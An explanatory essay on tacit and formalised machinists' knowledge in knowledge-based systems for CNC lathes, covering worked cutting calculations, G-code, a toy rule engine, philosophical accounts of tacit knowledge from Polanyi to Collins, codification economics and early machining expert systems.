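# Tacit and formalised knowledge in knowledge-based systems built into programmable manufacturing machinery

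## What are programmable machines and knowledge-based systems?

A machine tool is a power-driven machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that shapes metal by cutting it. A skilled worker, the machinist, guides the cut by hand on a conventional machine tool, while motors following coded instructions guide it on a programmable one. A knowledge-based system, also called an expert system, is a computer program that draws conclusions by applying stored rules about a field to the facts of a case. Since the 1980s engineers have tried to combine these systems with programmable machines by writing what machinists know into rules that run on the machine or beside it.

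Machinists cannot easily write down everything they know. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous, and the sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into kinds. Formalised knowledge is knowledge that someone has written as rules, formulas, tables or programs, so that others can apply it without the person who supplied it. Making even a simple metal part requires both tacit and formalised knowledge.

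### One part, made by hand

A machinist can make a short steel shaft from a round bar 50 mm in diameter. The drawing specifies a diameter of 46 mm along the first 100 mm. The machinist removes the extra metal by turning, in which a lathe spins the bar while a cutting tool moves along it and peels off a layer.

Much of the work comes before the first cut. Scott (1987), in *Craft skills in flexible manufacturing systems*, lists what a machinist must decide from the drawing: the order of the cuts, how to hold the bar, which tool to use, how fast to run, what cutting fluid to apply and how to measure the result. These decisions affect one another. The speed, for example, depends on the metal, the tool's material and shape, the size of the bar, the speeds the lathe can reach, the number of parts and the finish the drawing requires.

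The machinist then clamps the bar and the tool, judging by feel how to hold them firmly without distorting the work. Usually, roughing cuts first take off most of the metal, then a faster finishing cut brings the part to size and leaves a good surface. Afterwards the machinist measures the diameter and compares the surface, by eye and touch, with sample plates of known finish.

During the cut, the machinist watches for ragged or discoloured swarf (the waste metal coming off the tool) and listens for changes in the sound. Both are signs of trouble with the tool or the coolant, but they are often ambiguous. Scott counts over a dozen possible causes of chatter, a vibration between tool and work that leaves ridges on the surface. They include a wrong speed or feed, a worn or loose tool and a badly held bar, and several can be present at once. Machinists also make up for faults in the machine.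 Scott describes them putting their own weight on it to counter the flexing of its frame, and notes that no two machines behave exactly alike, even two of the same model.

### The same part, made by program

Other parts of the job are easy to formalise. The cutting speed is the speed at which metal passes the tool, in metres per minute. The feed is the distance that the tool advances, usually in millimetres for each turn of the bar. Suppose the machinist has settled on 150 m/min and 0.2 mm per revolution. The lathe needs a rotation speed, so somebody has to convert. One turn carries πD millimetres of metal past the tool, where D is the diameter, and therefore

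N = 1000v / (πD) = (1000 × 150) / (3.1416 × 50) ≈ 955 revolutions per minute.

At 0.2 mm per revolution the tool advances 0.2 × 955 ≈ 191 mm per minute, so the 100 mm cut takes about 31 seconds, whoever does the calculation. *Turning formulas and definitions*, a page by the tool manufacturer Sandvik Coromant, gives the same equations, and Red Seal's *Formulas*, a Canadian trade-certification sheet, includes the one for rotation speed.

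The formula is fully formalised, but the values put into it, 150 and 0.2, may be only partly so. Harrington, an engineering writer whom Scott quotes, recalled that the old-time machinist looked up such figures in a "well-thumbed (and probably obsolete) handbook", remembered what had worked last time, or ran at a speed that intuition suggested was safe.

Numerical control (NC) is the control of a machine tool by a coded program. Engineers at MIT demonstrated a milling machine of this kind in 1952, running from punched tape. (A rival method, record-playback, stored a machinist's own movements and replayed them.) In the 1970s microprocessors made it practical to put a small computer on each machine, which gave computer numerical control, or CNC, and let people correct a program at the machine without punching a new tape. The program for one kind of part is a part program. For the shaft, once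 earlier lines have brought the tool to the end of the bar at the right depth, it might continue like this:

```
G21 G97 S955 M3
G95 G1 Z-100 F0.2
```

Each line, or block, consists of "words", each a letter followed by a number, as *The NIST RS274/NGC Interpreter* (Kramer, Proctor and Michaloski, 1994) explains for one common version of the code. In the first line, G21 sets the units to millimetres, G97 selects a fixed rotation speed, S955 sets that speed and M3 starts the spindle, which turns the bar. In the second line, G95 selects feed per revolution, F0.2 sets the feed to 0.2 mm and G1 commands a straight move at that feed. Z is the direction along the bar, so Z-100 ends the move 100 mm in from the bar's end. Many commands stay in force until another replaces them, so the next straight cut would not need its own G1.

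The numbers are universal, but the meaning of some codes varies between control systems. In LinuxCNC, a free control program for machine tools, G95 means feed per revolution, as it does here. In the lathe code list of the American builder Haas, G99 means feed per revolution and G95 starts a threading operation. M commands in the Haas list take effect at the end of their line, so a programmer for such a lathe starts the spindle on one line and makes the cut on a later one, as in the example.

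A control can also calculate the spindle speed. At 955 revolutions per minute, a bar that has been cut down to 46 mm in diameter has a surface speed of only 138 m/min. If the programmer writes G96 S150 instead of G97 S955, the control keeps the surface speed at 150 m/min by turning the bar faster as it gets thinner, as NPTEL's Indian engineering course *CNC programming* explains. At 46 mm, that means about 1,038 revolutions per minute.

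In many firms a specialist in an office, the part programmer, wrote the program and took over much of the machinist's planning. According to Scott, though, a skilled worker still commonly had to "prove out" the first run of a new program by correcting mistakes and removing wasteful movements, and operators could still raise or lower the programmed speed and feed with an override control.

Manufacturers then linked the machines together. A flexible manufacturing system (FMS) is a group of computer-controlled machines with automatic transport between them, all run by a central computer. Workers clamp each part once, away from the machines, and the system carries it from machine to machine. An FMS usually handles a family of similar parts, such as valves of slightly different sizes that all need the same milling, drilling and boring. The British firm Molins pioneered the idea in the late 1960s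 with System 24, which never got beyond demonstration because the computers of the time were too weak. Scott counted 52 FMS projects planned or in operation in Britain by June 1987.

### A knowledge-based system in three rules

A lathe control that works out its own rotation speed contains some knowledge about cutting, but this does not make it a knowledge-based system. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, illustrate the distinction with a payroll program. The program has tax law built in, but only in a form that produces pay slips, and somebody would have to recode it before it could give tax advice. They reserve "knowledge-based" for programs that store their knowledge explicitly, separate from any single use of it, and have some flexibility in how they use it.

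Such a program has two main parts, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter about a medical expert system of the 1970s, calls the knowledge base and the inference engine. In a rule-based system the knowledge base holds IF–THEN rules. The inference engine is a general procedure that compares the rules with the known facts, applies the rules that match and adds their conclusions to the facts. Here is an invented knowledge base for the shaft:

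- Rule 1: IF the bar is steel AND the tool is carbide, THEN set the cutting speed to 150 m/min and the feed to 0.2 mm per revolution.
- Rule 2: IF there is chatter AND the bar and tool are secure, THEN the cut is too heavy.
- Rule 3: IF the cut is too heavy AND the feed is above 0.1, THEN lower the feed by 0.05 and delete the facts "there is chatter" and "the cut is too heavy".

At the start the facts are that the bar is steel, that the tool is carbide and that both are secure. The engine goes through the rules. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds the speed and the feed to the facts. Rule 2 does not match, because nobody has reported chatter, and Rule 3 does not match either. No rule is left to apply, and the engine stops. (Engines of this type do not normally apply a rule twice to the same facts, so Rule 1 does not go on firing for ever.)

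Halfway along the bar, the operator hears chatter and presses a key, which adds a fact and starts the engine again. Rule 2 now matches and adds the conclusion that the cut is too heavy. That conclusion is also a fact, and it makes Rule 3 match. Rule 3 lowers the feed from 0.20 to 0.15 mm per revolution, so the tool advances at about 143 mm per minute instead of 191. Rule 3 also clears the old report. Otherwise the engine would immediately apply the rule again and lower the feed to 0.10 without any new report.

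All the reasoning here is mechanical, and a clerk who had never seen a lathe could do it with a pencil. But the engine can do nothing about chatter until "there is chatter" is among the facts. Somebody has to recognise the chatter, or a sensor has to pick up the vibration and another program has to distinguish it from ordinary noise. The same is true of "the bar and tool are secure". The three rules apply only after the machinist's perceptual skill, or a substitute for it, has supplied these facts.

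The rules are also crude. Rule 2 excludes two of the dozen or more causes of chatter and treats all other chatter as the result of too heavy a cut. If the real cause is a worn tool, the system lowers the feed and leaves the worn tool in place. A larger knowledge base could have a rule for each cause, but it would need more facts, which somebody would also have to supply. Bobrow and colleagues call such systems shallow. The medical system MYCIN linked symptoms to diseases without modelling how a disease causes its symptoms, and the three rules above likewise contain no explanation of why a tool vibrates.

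Shallow systems could still be very useful. The best-known industrial example was R1, later called XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which components a customer's order needed and how they fitted together. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules, and the system later grew to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years of work. By 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it configured over 97 percent of orders for one family of computers. Three earlier attempts with ordinary programming had failed, at least partly because the programmers found it hard to change one part of the program without disrupting others. R1's task was very different from listening to a lathe, however, because the facts it needed were already in a database and a purchase order.

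### Who wrote the rules

The people who built these systems called themselves knowledge engineers. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) described their work as the art of applying artificial intelligence methods to problems that needed experts' knowledge to solve. A knowledge engineer spent a lot of time talking to an expert. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter that draws on experience with the early chemistry program DENDRAL, describes a dialogue in which the engineer and the expert first name the relevant concepts and spell out how they are related. The engineer has to learn enough of the expert's vocabulary to ask sensible questions, while the expert gradually learns how the program is built.

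Sometimes no single expert had all the knowledge a system needed. When a team at Xerox began work on Pride, a system for designing the paper path inside copying machines, they found the knowledge spread among many engineers with different specialities. Some could produce plausible designs but could not analyse them to see whether they met the requirements. Others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs.

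### Before the cut, beside the operator, or in control

A knowledge-based system for machining can use the drawing, the material and the list of available tools to produce a plan or a part program before anyone cuts metal. Rule 1 belongs in this kind of system. Because cutting has not started, the system has to predict chatter, for instance with a rule that calls for lighter cuts on a long, thin bar. Somebody can check the plan before the machine runs, which reduces the harm a bad rule can do.

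A system can also advise the operator at the machine. The operator reports what is happening, the system suggests a cause or a remedy, and the operator decides whether to act on the suggestion. MYCIN advised doctors this way, through a question-and-answer consultation. Xerox similarly designed Pride as an assistant to the engineer, because its builders expected it would always lack some design knowledge. On the shop floor, this leaves the recognition of chatter to a person who is good at it, but the advice is only as good as what the operator reports.

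Finally, a system can control the cut itself, taking its facts from sensors and sending its conclusions straight to the motors. Simple versions of this, known as adaptive control, do not need a knowledge base. Haas' *Lathe NGC Operator's Manual* (2023) describes a setting for what the lathe should do when a tool becomes overloaded. One option beeps and leaves the response to the operator, others stop the machine, and AUTOFEED lowers the feed to keep the load within its limit.

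Sandvik Coromant's power formula shows roughly what that involves. The power a cut needs is the cutting speed times the depth of cut, the feed and the metal's resistance to cutting, divided by 60,000. At a feed of 0.20 mm per revolution and a depth of 2 mm, with a round figure of 2,000 newtons per square millimetre for the steel's resistance, the cut needs 2 kW. If a bar comes in oversize and the depth rises to 3 mm, the cut needs 3 kW. A control with a limit of 2.4 kW would then have to reduce the feed to 0.16 mm per revolution.

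This happens faster than any operator could manage, but once the load has passed the limit, the operator can no longer use the buttons on the Haas control to change the feed. The manual warns against using AUTOFEED for thread milling or with certain tapping tools, where it can cause unpredictable results or even a crash, so somebody has to remember to turn it off for those jobs.

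## Why can skilled workers not state all that they know?

People who write rules for a machine depend on experts to answer their questions, and experts answer some of them poorly. In *‘Tacit knowledge’*, a survey of how researchers use the term, Gourlay retells the case of a lime kiln operator who left an interview exclaiming that the kiln did not sound right. When somebody later pressed him to explain, he could not, or would not, describe the sound. He said that it was nothing scientific and that he just knew.

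If skilled workers have not stated what they know because they are unwilling, or because nobody has asked them properly, then with time and money it might be possible to turn their knowledge into rules. Several philosophers have argued that the difficulty goes deeper, but their arguments prove different things, and some prove less than people often think.

### From the tool to the work

Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, started from the way people use tools. One of his favourite examples, which Tsoukas (2002) sets out at length in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, is driving a nail. The person keeps their attention on the nail but is also aware of the hammer pressing on the palm, and uses that feeling to guide the strokes. Polanyi called the awareness of the nail focal and the awareness of the palm subsidiary, and held that the two exclude each other. A pianist who shifts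 her attention from the music to her fingers plays clumsily or stops altogether.

Polanyi summarised the problem as "we can know more than we can tell". A dentist exploring a cavity with a probe, for example, stops noticing the pressure on her fingers and feels the cavity at the far end of the instrument. A machinist at the handwheel of a conventional lathe presumably does the same, feeling the tool cutting rather than the wheel pushing back.

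He also had an example in which somebody can tell. A cyclist who begins to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the resulting curve brings the bicycle upright again. Polanyi gave the rule as a proportion: for a given angle of imbalance, the radius of the curve grows with the square of the speed. With the constants filled in, it is roughly

r = v² / (g tan α)

where r is the radius, v the speed, α the angle and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². A rider who is 5 degrees off balance at 5 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed the radius is about 7 metres, which is one reason why slow cycling is hard.

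Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not help a beginner. Tsoukas gives two reasons from Polanyi. A rule can guide action only once the person has absorbed it so thoroughly that they are no longer conscious of it, and the formula leaves out many other details that matter and that the rider does not know.

Polanyi's argument shows that people cannot attend to the clues they rely on while they are relying on them. Somebody else can still state those clues, for example by filming a cyclist or measuring the forces and writing down what happens. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Thornton quotes Collins's remark that no human can ride a bicycle by following the formula for balancing, but that a robot with much faster reactions might.

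Tsoukas goes further, arguing that people can show tacit knowledge only in what they do. He objects to management writers who treat it as knowledge that has yet to be made explicit, among them Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, whose best-known case is the design of a bread-making machine. He may well be right about the person who has the skill. But Gourlay distinguishes the knowledge behind someone's action from the rules an observer can infer by studying it, and those rules may be enough for a machine even if they never guided the worker. This gives knowledge engineers a reason to watch experts as well as interview them.

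### Rules that need more rules

In his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that skill cannot consist of consulting rules, because this would lead to an endless regress. Suppose a machinist could act skilfully only by first considering a rule, such as "lower the feed when there is chatter". A poor machinist may remember this rule at the wrong moment, or apply it when the real trouble is a worn tool. Choosing the rule skilfully would therefore require a second rule about when to use it, choosing the second would require a third, and so on, and the machinist would never start work. Since machinists do start work, they must perform some skilled acts without first consulting a rule.

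But the regress can stop anywhere, so Ryle's argument does not identify any particular thing that a machinist cannot state. Some philosophers doubt that the regress starts at all. In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without separately considering it, as they do when they open a door by turning the knob.

A knowledge-based system avoids the regress more simply, because its programmers build the procedure for applying rules into the inference engine. Ryle's argument therefore does not rule out a machine that works by rules. It is a problem only for a knowledge engineer who expects a machinist to have a complete set of rules in mind.

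In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understood the order as "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misapply those words too, because no rule contains all the rules for its own application.

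Several sociologists concluded that the practice of a group settles what counts as going on in the same way, and that newcomers learn this practice by taking part. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he came to Wittgenstein through Peter Winch's book *The Idea of a Social Science*. In 1971 he was already describing scientists who learned to build a laser as people learning a new language. He had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him that he was writing about tacit knowledge.

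The argument applies to ordinary instructions. Engineering drawings often carry a note such as "break sharp edges", meaning that the machinist should take the sharpness off. A newcomer might round every edge by two millimetres. The designer could specify a range, for example 0.2 to 0.5 mm, but the newcomer might then also blunt the crests of a screw thread, or an edge that has to stay sharp to seal. Each correction must itself be interpreted. Machine codes also need interpretation, since the characters G95 do not by themselves determine whether they set a feed or start a threading operation.

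Wittgenstein's argument shows that no written rule is complete by itself. This usually does no harm, because machinists who trained in the same shop break edges in much the same way, and a control always reads G95 as its builders intended. Problems arise when people take a rule to a new shop or a new control, or apply it to a case its author had not thought of. The argument does not settle how much of the missing detail a particular shop needs to write down.

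### Leaving the rules behind

Ryle and Wittgenstein argued about rules in general. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician at Berkeley, described what happens to rules as a person gets better at something. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) distinguishes five stages, which they illustrated partly with drivers:

1. A **novice** follows rules that take no experience to apply, such as changing gear at a speed that the instructor has named.
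2. An **advanced beginner** has met enough real cases to use clues that nobody has defined, such as the sound of the engine, alongside the rules.
3. A **competent** driver faces more clues and rules than anyone could handle at once, and so chooses a goal and a plan and attends to what matters for them.
4. A **proficient** driver sees immediately what sort of situation this is, for example that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off.
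5. An **expert** sees what to do as well, and has eased off before any deciding takes place.

The brothers supported this with an experiment on the chess master Julio Kaplan. He played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is not much evidence, but the result suggests that a master can play strongly with little or no deliberate calculation. It does not rule out that his brain was following rules he was unaware of, which was the possibility that mattered to people who built expert systems.

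Experts seem to vary in whether they can recall the rules they first learned. In research that Gourlay reviews, doctors make routine diagnoses without thinking about the biology they once studied, but can recall it when a case goes wrong. Experienced typists cannot fill in the letters on a blank keyboard, although they must once have learned each position consciously. A machinist who gives a knowledge engineer a neat rule may be remembering what an instructor taught rather than describing how they work now. The Dreyfuses expected expert systems, because they are made of such rules, to reach competence but not go beyond it.

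Collins accepts that skilled typists slow down when they think about the rules, but denies that much can be learned about typing from this. A machine that scans a page and types it out again could follow rules as fast as any human typist. In his view, the fifth stage depends on how human brains and hands work, and a machine need not work the same way to type as well.

### Collins's three kinds

Collins thinks that earlier writers, including himself, failed to distinguish several reasons why knowledge stays unstated. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) separates three, and in a reply to its reviewers he said he was "ready to go down with the ship" to defend the division.

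Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated simply because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Gourlay's survey gives an industrial example, though it does not use Collins's term for it. A foreman could tell that his factory was exceeding its permitted dust emissions when he could no longer see the hands of a clock on the far side of the building. He could have told anyone who asked. People can put relational knowledge into words, a bit at a time, once they discover that someone lacks it.

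Somatic tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's ability to balance, is held in the body. People who have it usually cannot describe it, but scientists can in principle work out what the body is doing and either explain it or build a machine that does the same job.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires this knowledge as well as balance. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary of Collins's book for practitioners, quotes him on how cyclists make eye contact with drivers at a junction, which they have to do differently in Amsterdam, London, Rome or Delhi. His example closest to manufacturing is a master baker. Collins argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far the finished product may vary and still be acceptable.

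According to Collins, only collective tacit knowledge resists being made explicit in principle. He says that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there, though some genius may explain the social world tomorrow. He compares the situation to that of gravity in Newton's time, when people could trace the effects of a force that they could not explain.

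Collins's claim that the task is impossible is a judgement about the prospects of social science, and nobody has proved it. Commoncog's author thinks that Collins is wrong. One of Collins's standard examples, the ability to speak a language acceptably, has also become harder to use since computer programs learned to do it from large amounts of text. Nobody has written out the rules that those programs follow, but Collins counts building a machine that does a task as one way of making knowledge explicit. By that standard, the limit of what can be made explicit has already moved.

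Commoncog draws attention to a reversal in the book. People pick up collective knowledge from birth without noticing, find bodily skills somewhat harder, and often find relational knowledge hardest of all, because they depend on somebody else to reveal it. For anyone writing rules the order of difficulty runs the other way. The three kinds also usually occur together in one piece of work, so labelling a whole trade with one of them is a mistake, and Collins complains about a reviewer who did this with craftsmen. (With Martin Kusch he had earlier divided actions too, into mimeomorphic ones, which people can do by repeating the same behaviour, and polimorphic ones, whose right behaviour depends on the social setting.)

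### A laser and a crystal

Collins studied physicists, whose work ought to be among the easiest to pass on in writing. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of carbon dioxide laser that already worked in other laboratories. The published papers gave the cross-section of the electrodes, instructions for machining them and even the manufacturers' part numbers. Yet nobody built a working copy without personal contact with people who already had one, and even a scientist who had one working laser found it surprisingly hard to build another.

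One cause was the length of an electrical lead at the top of the device. A long lead has too much inductance, so it opposes rapid changes in current. Early on, the scientists did not necessarily know this, but those who copied an existing design also copied its short lead.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a later case more closely. The quality factor, Q, of a material indicates how slowly a piece of it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. Physicists who were designing detectors for gravitational waves wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire of up to 400 million at room temperature, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists had their doubts. The time in which the vibration falls to half its size is

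t = (ln 2 × Q) / (πf)

where f is the frequency. Collins gives about 40,000 vibrations per second for the small crystals in these experiments. At a Q of 400 million, such a crystal takes some 37 minutes to reach half its amplitude. At 20 million it takes less than two.

In the summer of 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 different ways of hanging it but got no higher than about 20 million. Checkhov then looked in the Moscow notebooks and reported that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group still trusted him because they had watched him work. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and in mid-June, after working about 90 hours in a week,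 they measured a Q of over 100 million, the first such result in the West. A member of the group later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present.

Much of what the Glasgow group learned can be written in a few lines. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and any energy that leaks into the thread makes the reading too low. Checkhov used a thread as short as possible, so that it was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal, and fine Chinese silk where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire. Before each trial he pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as they did, and he saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days after they would have accepted the result.

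The grease is harder to describe in a few lines. The thread needs a thin film of fat where it touches the crystal. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One method was to draw the thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear, but only some people had suitable skin, so the laboratory notebook recorded "Fred-grease" and "George-grease". One experimenter could tell by looking that a film was slightly too thin, but could not give a measurement.

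These studies only partly support the division into three kinds. In 2001 Collins was still using an earlier list of five, which included secrets, things that people can point to but not describe, and abilities like language that might never be explained. He found that the Moscow and Glasgow groups had exchanged nothing of the last type, because they already shared the "language of science". He now says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. Both studies are good evidence that experts leave out things they could have said or could have found out, but weak evidence for the claim about collective knowledge, which rests on examples such as traffic and the baker.

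Collins proposed that scientists record some of the missing knowledge by reporting how hard an experiment was. They could state, for instance, that the first result took 17 months and some 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs of two hours each. Readers would then know how long to keep trying before giving up.

### Eight uses of one term

Gourlay doubts that "tacit knowledge" refers to a single thing. Reviewing studies of people at work, he counted eight uses of the term. He sets aside the two that concern groups or organisations, leaving six that concern individuals.

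| What researchers call tacit knowledge | An example | Gourlay's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People can do something but cannot give an account of it | A lawyer building an argument from precedents | Keep the term |
| People feel that something is so, and nobody has checked | The kiln operator | Doubtful: some of it may be bias |
| Experts act without thinking of what they learned, but can recall it | A doctor making a routine diagnosis | Drop the term |
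| Inborn tendencies affect how people work | Trainee teachers' intuitions about teaching, in part | Keep the term |
| People bring habits from their culture or earlier life | Clashing routines after a company merger | Keep the term |
| Some people know something that others do not, and could say it | The foreman and the clock | Drop the term |

Anyone who stops calling the foreman's knowledge tacit would also have to stop using the word for much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Wanting tidier language is reasonable, but the change makes little difference to a knowledge engineer, who wants the foreman's rule whatever it is called.

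Gourlay raises a more serious objection to the laser and sapphire studies. The laser builders did not know that the short lead mattered. Collins infers from their success that they knew it tacitly, and Gourlay replies that this amounts to calling ignorance a kind of knowledge. Thornton agrees about the lead, which was short because the scientists had copied it, not because they were responding to its length. Collins, however, defines knowing something as knowing how to do it, so for him people who can build the laser know how.

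Interviews would not have revealed that the length of the lead mattered. Somebody had to build a laser with a long lead and watch it fail. The same must be true of some habits on the shop floor, which may work for reasons that nobody there has considered. Other habits may have no effect, and workers cannot always tell which of their habits matter.

Thornton also objects that Collins has changed the subject from people's knowledge to the tasks they do. On Collins's account, a typist's knowledge becomes less tacit as soon as someone builds a machine that types, although nothing about the typist has changed. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but it may not matter to an engineer who wants the task done.

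### What it costs to write things down

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, the economists Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacitness, a term that they thought economists used too loosely. As Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, they divide knowledge into what people have already put into words, what they could put into words but have not, and what they cannot put into words at all. They set aside the last group as "not very interesting". Whether people write down the knowledge that they could put into words depends on the costs and benefits.

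Formalising what a skilled worker knows can take a lot of work. If a shop has no settled vocabulary for the subject, somebody has to create one, along with a model of how the parts of the problem fit together, before anyone can write a useful rule. Somebody then has to keep all of this consistent and up to date. In an invented example, an engineer needs six hours to find out, test and write up a machinist's way of holding an awkward part, and one hour a year to check that the instructions still apply. The instructions save another worker 15 minutes each time the shop makes the part. If the shop makes it every week, they save 13 hours a year and make up for the engineer's time within about six months. If the shop makes it twice a year, they save only half an hour a year, less than the yearly check takes, so it makes more sense to leave the method in the machinist's head.

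Cowan and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a piece of knowledge inexpressible must show that people have seriously tried to express it. Their argument does not depend on how much unwritten knowledge could be written down. Robin Cowan's *Expert Systems: Aspects of and Limitations to the Codifiability of Knowledge* (2001) applied this test to attempts to build expert systems, several of them in metalworking, and found that the systems captured some expertise almost completely, some partly, and some hardly at all with the technology of the time.

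They also had an explanation for studies like Collins's. A group may have a "codebook", such as a manual or a body of theory, that its members know so well that they never open it, so an observer concludes that their knowledge is tacit. This must sometimes happen, but it fits the sapphire case badly. The Russians had published a book that mentioned the film of fat, with pork fat as an example, and included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. Although the book was available, the Glasgow group still needed Checkhov's help. Readers could easily take the diagram for a schematic drawing, and the remark about fat did not specify how much to use.

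Paul Duguid's reply to the economists generalises this with an argument close to Wittgenstein's. Readers need to know how to use a codebook. If the instructions are in the same book, the explanation is circular, and if they are in another book, that one needs instructions too. Kimble adds more practical worries. A firm that writes down what makes it better than its competitors also makes its advantage easier to copy. Communities keep changing their private language, so whoever maintains a codebook for them must keep updating it, which may be prohibitively expensive. Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, went further and rejected the division into tacit and codified knowledge.

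By 2007 the debate over codifying knowledge seemed stuck. *The “codification debate” revisited* (Balconi, Pozzali and Viale, 2007) suggested that this was because both sides were treating different types of tacit knowledge as one. An earlier study of steel, semiconductors and mechanical engineering, *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry* (Balconi, 2002), reported a wave of codification over two decades, after which tacit knowledge was still crucial but its role had changed. It now complemented written knowledge, and consisted of things like knowing how to approach a problem and how to interpret data. This is some evidence against both extremes, since firms had written down a great deal but still needed people who knew things that were not in the documents.

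### One machinist's knowledge

One machinist's knowledge can include all three of Collins's kinds. For example, she might know how to hold a thin-walled part without bending it, be able to feel when the tool is starting to drag, and know what surface finish a regular customer will accept.

A machinist holds a thin-walled part by slipping a thin strip of brass under one jaw of the vice. Nobody has written this down, either because nobody asked her or because she would rather keep it to herself. It is relational knowledge, and a knowledge engineer could make it a rule in an afternoon: IF the wall is thinner than 3 mm, THEN put a 0.1 mm strip under the left jaw. Whether the rule is worth writing depends on how often the part is made. She would still tighten the vice by feel, so the rule might also need a torque figure.

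The machinist's knowledge of the tool's drag is somatic: she feels it through the handwheel of a conventional lathe but cannot give it a number. A sensor can. For the steel shaft, with a cut 2 mm deep, a feed of 0.20 mm and a resistance of 2,000 newtons per square millimetre, the main force on the tool is 2,000 × 2 × 0.20 = 800 newtons. If wear raises the resistance by a fifth, the force rises to 960 newtons and the power from 2.0 to 2.4 kW. An engineer can write a rule that triggers a worn-tool warning at 2.3 kW. The rule does not reproduce what she feels, and it also triggers the warning when the bar is merely harder than usual, which she might recognise from the swarf or the sound. Engineers could add sensors for those clues too, so her skill can in principle be formalised, but in practice each further clue costs money and may be missed.

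Knowing what finish a customer will accept is the nearest thing here to the baker's tolerance, and this knowledge is mostly collective. A drawing can specify a maximum roughness, and an instrument can check it. But the machinist knows that this customer sends back handles with visible tool marks even when they pass the check, and has never complained about rough surfaces inside a housing. She has learned this from returned parts, conversations and knowing what people do with the product. Somebody could write a table of these preferences for each regular customer, which would work as long as the customers, their products and their own buyers' tastes stayed much the same. It would not cover a new customer or show when an existing customer's entry had gone out of date.

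## How were machinists' skills turned into rules, and how well did the rules work?

Long before anyone built an expert system, engineers had turned one piece of machinists' knowledge into a formula. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer better known for his theory of management, ran cutting tests for some 26 years and published the results in *On the Art of Cutting Metals* (1906). His equation for the life of a tool is

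VTⁿ = C

where V is the cutting speed in metres per minute and T is the time in minutes for which a cutting edge lasts. Somebody has to find the constants n and C by wearing out several edges at different speeds and fitting the equation to the results. C is the speed at which an edge would last exactly one minute.

Suppose n is 0.25 and C is 400, reasonable values for a carbide tool cutting steel. Rearranging the equation gives T = (C/V)^(1/n) = (400/V)⁴. At 200 m/min an edge lasts 2⁴ = 16 minutes, and at 160 m/min it lasts 2.5⁴, or about 39 minutes. Slowing down by a fifth makes the tool last more than twice as long. The steel shaft ran at 150 m/min, where an edge would last about 51 minutes. Each cut took 31 seconds, so the machinist could plan on turning 90-odd shafts before changing the edge.

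The equation does not determine how long a tool should last. A shop that loses two minutes at every tool change gets the most output with a tool life of (1/n − 1) × 2 = 6 minutes, which means cutting at about 256 m/min. If cutting edges are expensive, the best speed is lower.

The constants also leave out much that a machinist would consider. They hold for one tool material, one workpiece metal, one feed, depth and coolant, and one definition of "worn out". A small error in C causes a larger error in tool life, because the equation raises C/V to the fourth power. If a harder batch of steel lowers C from 400 to 360, the life at 200 m/min falls from 16 minutes to about 10.5. T is also an average, and some edges chip or snap long before then.

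### Asking the expert

In the mid-1980s a group at Carnegie Mellon University set out to formalise much more of the trade. Bourne (1987), in *The Automated Craftsman*, describes its main project, the Intelligent Machining Workstation, which the US Air Force funded. The group wanted a machine that could stand in for the skilled metalworker and still "make the first part right". A shop making only one part cannot scrap a few while it corrects the program, as a shop making thousands can. The group was willing to work more slowly for a better chance of a good part.

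The researchers turned to machinists because equations did not seem to be enough. Bourne argued that the physics of a manufacturing process is usually either too complex for any numerical model or covered only by models so specialised that each fits a single case.

Knowledge engineers usually began by interviewing machinists, but interviews alone rarely produced usable rules. According to Bourne, a machinist could plan how to make a particular part and give reasons for particular decisions, but usually could not generalise those reasons into rules for all parts.

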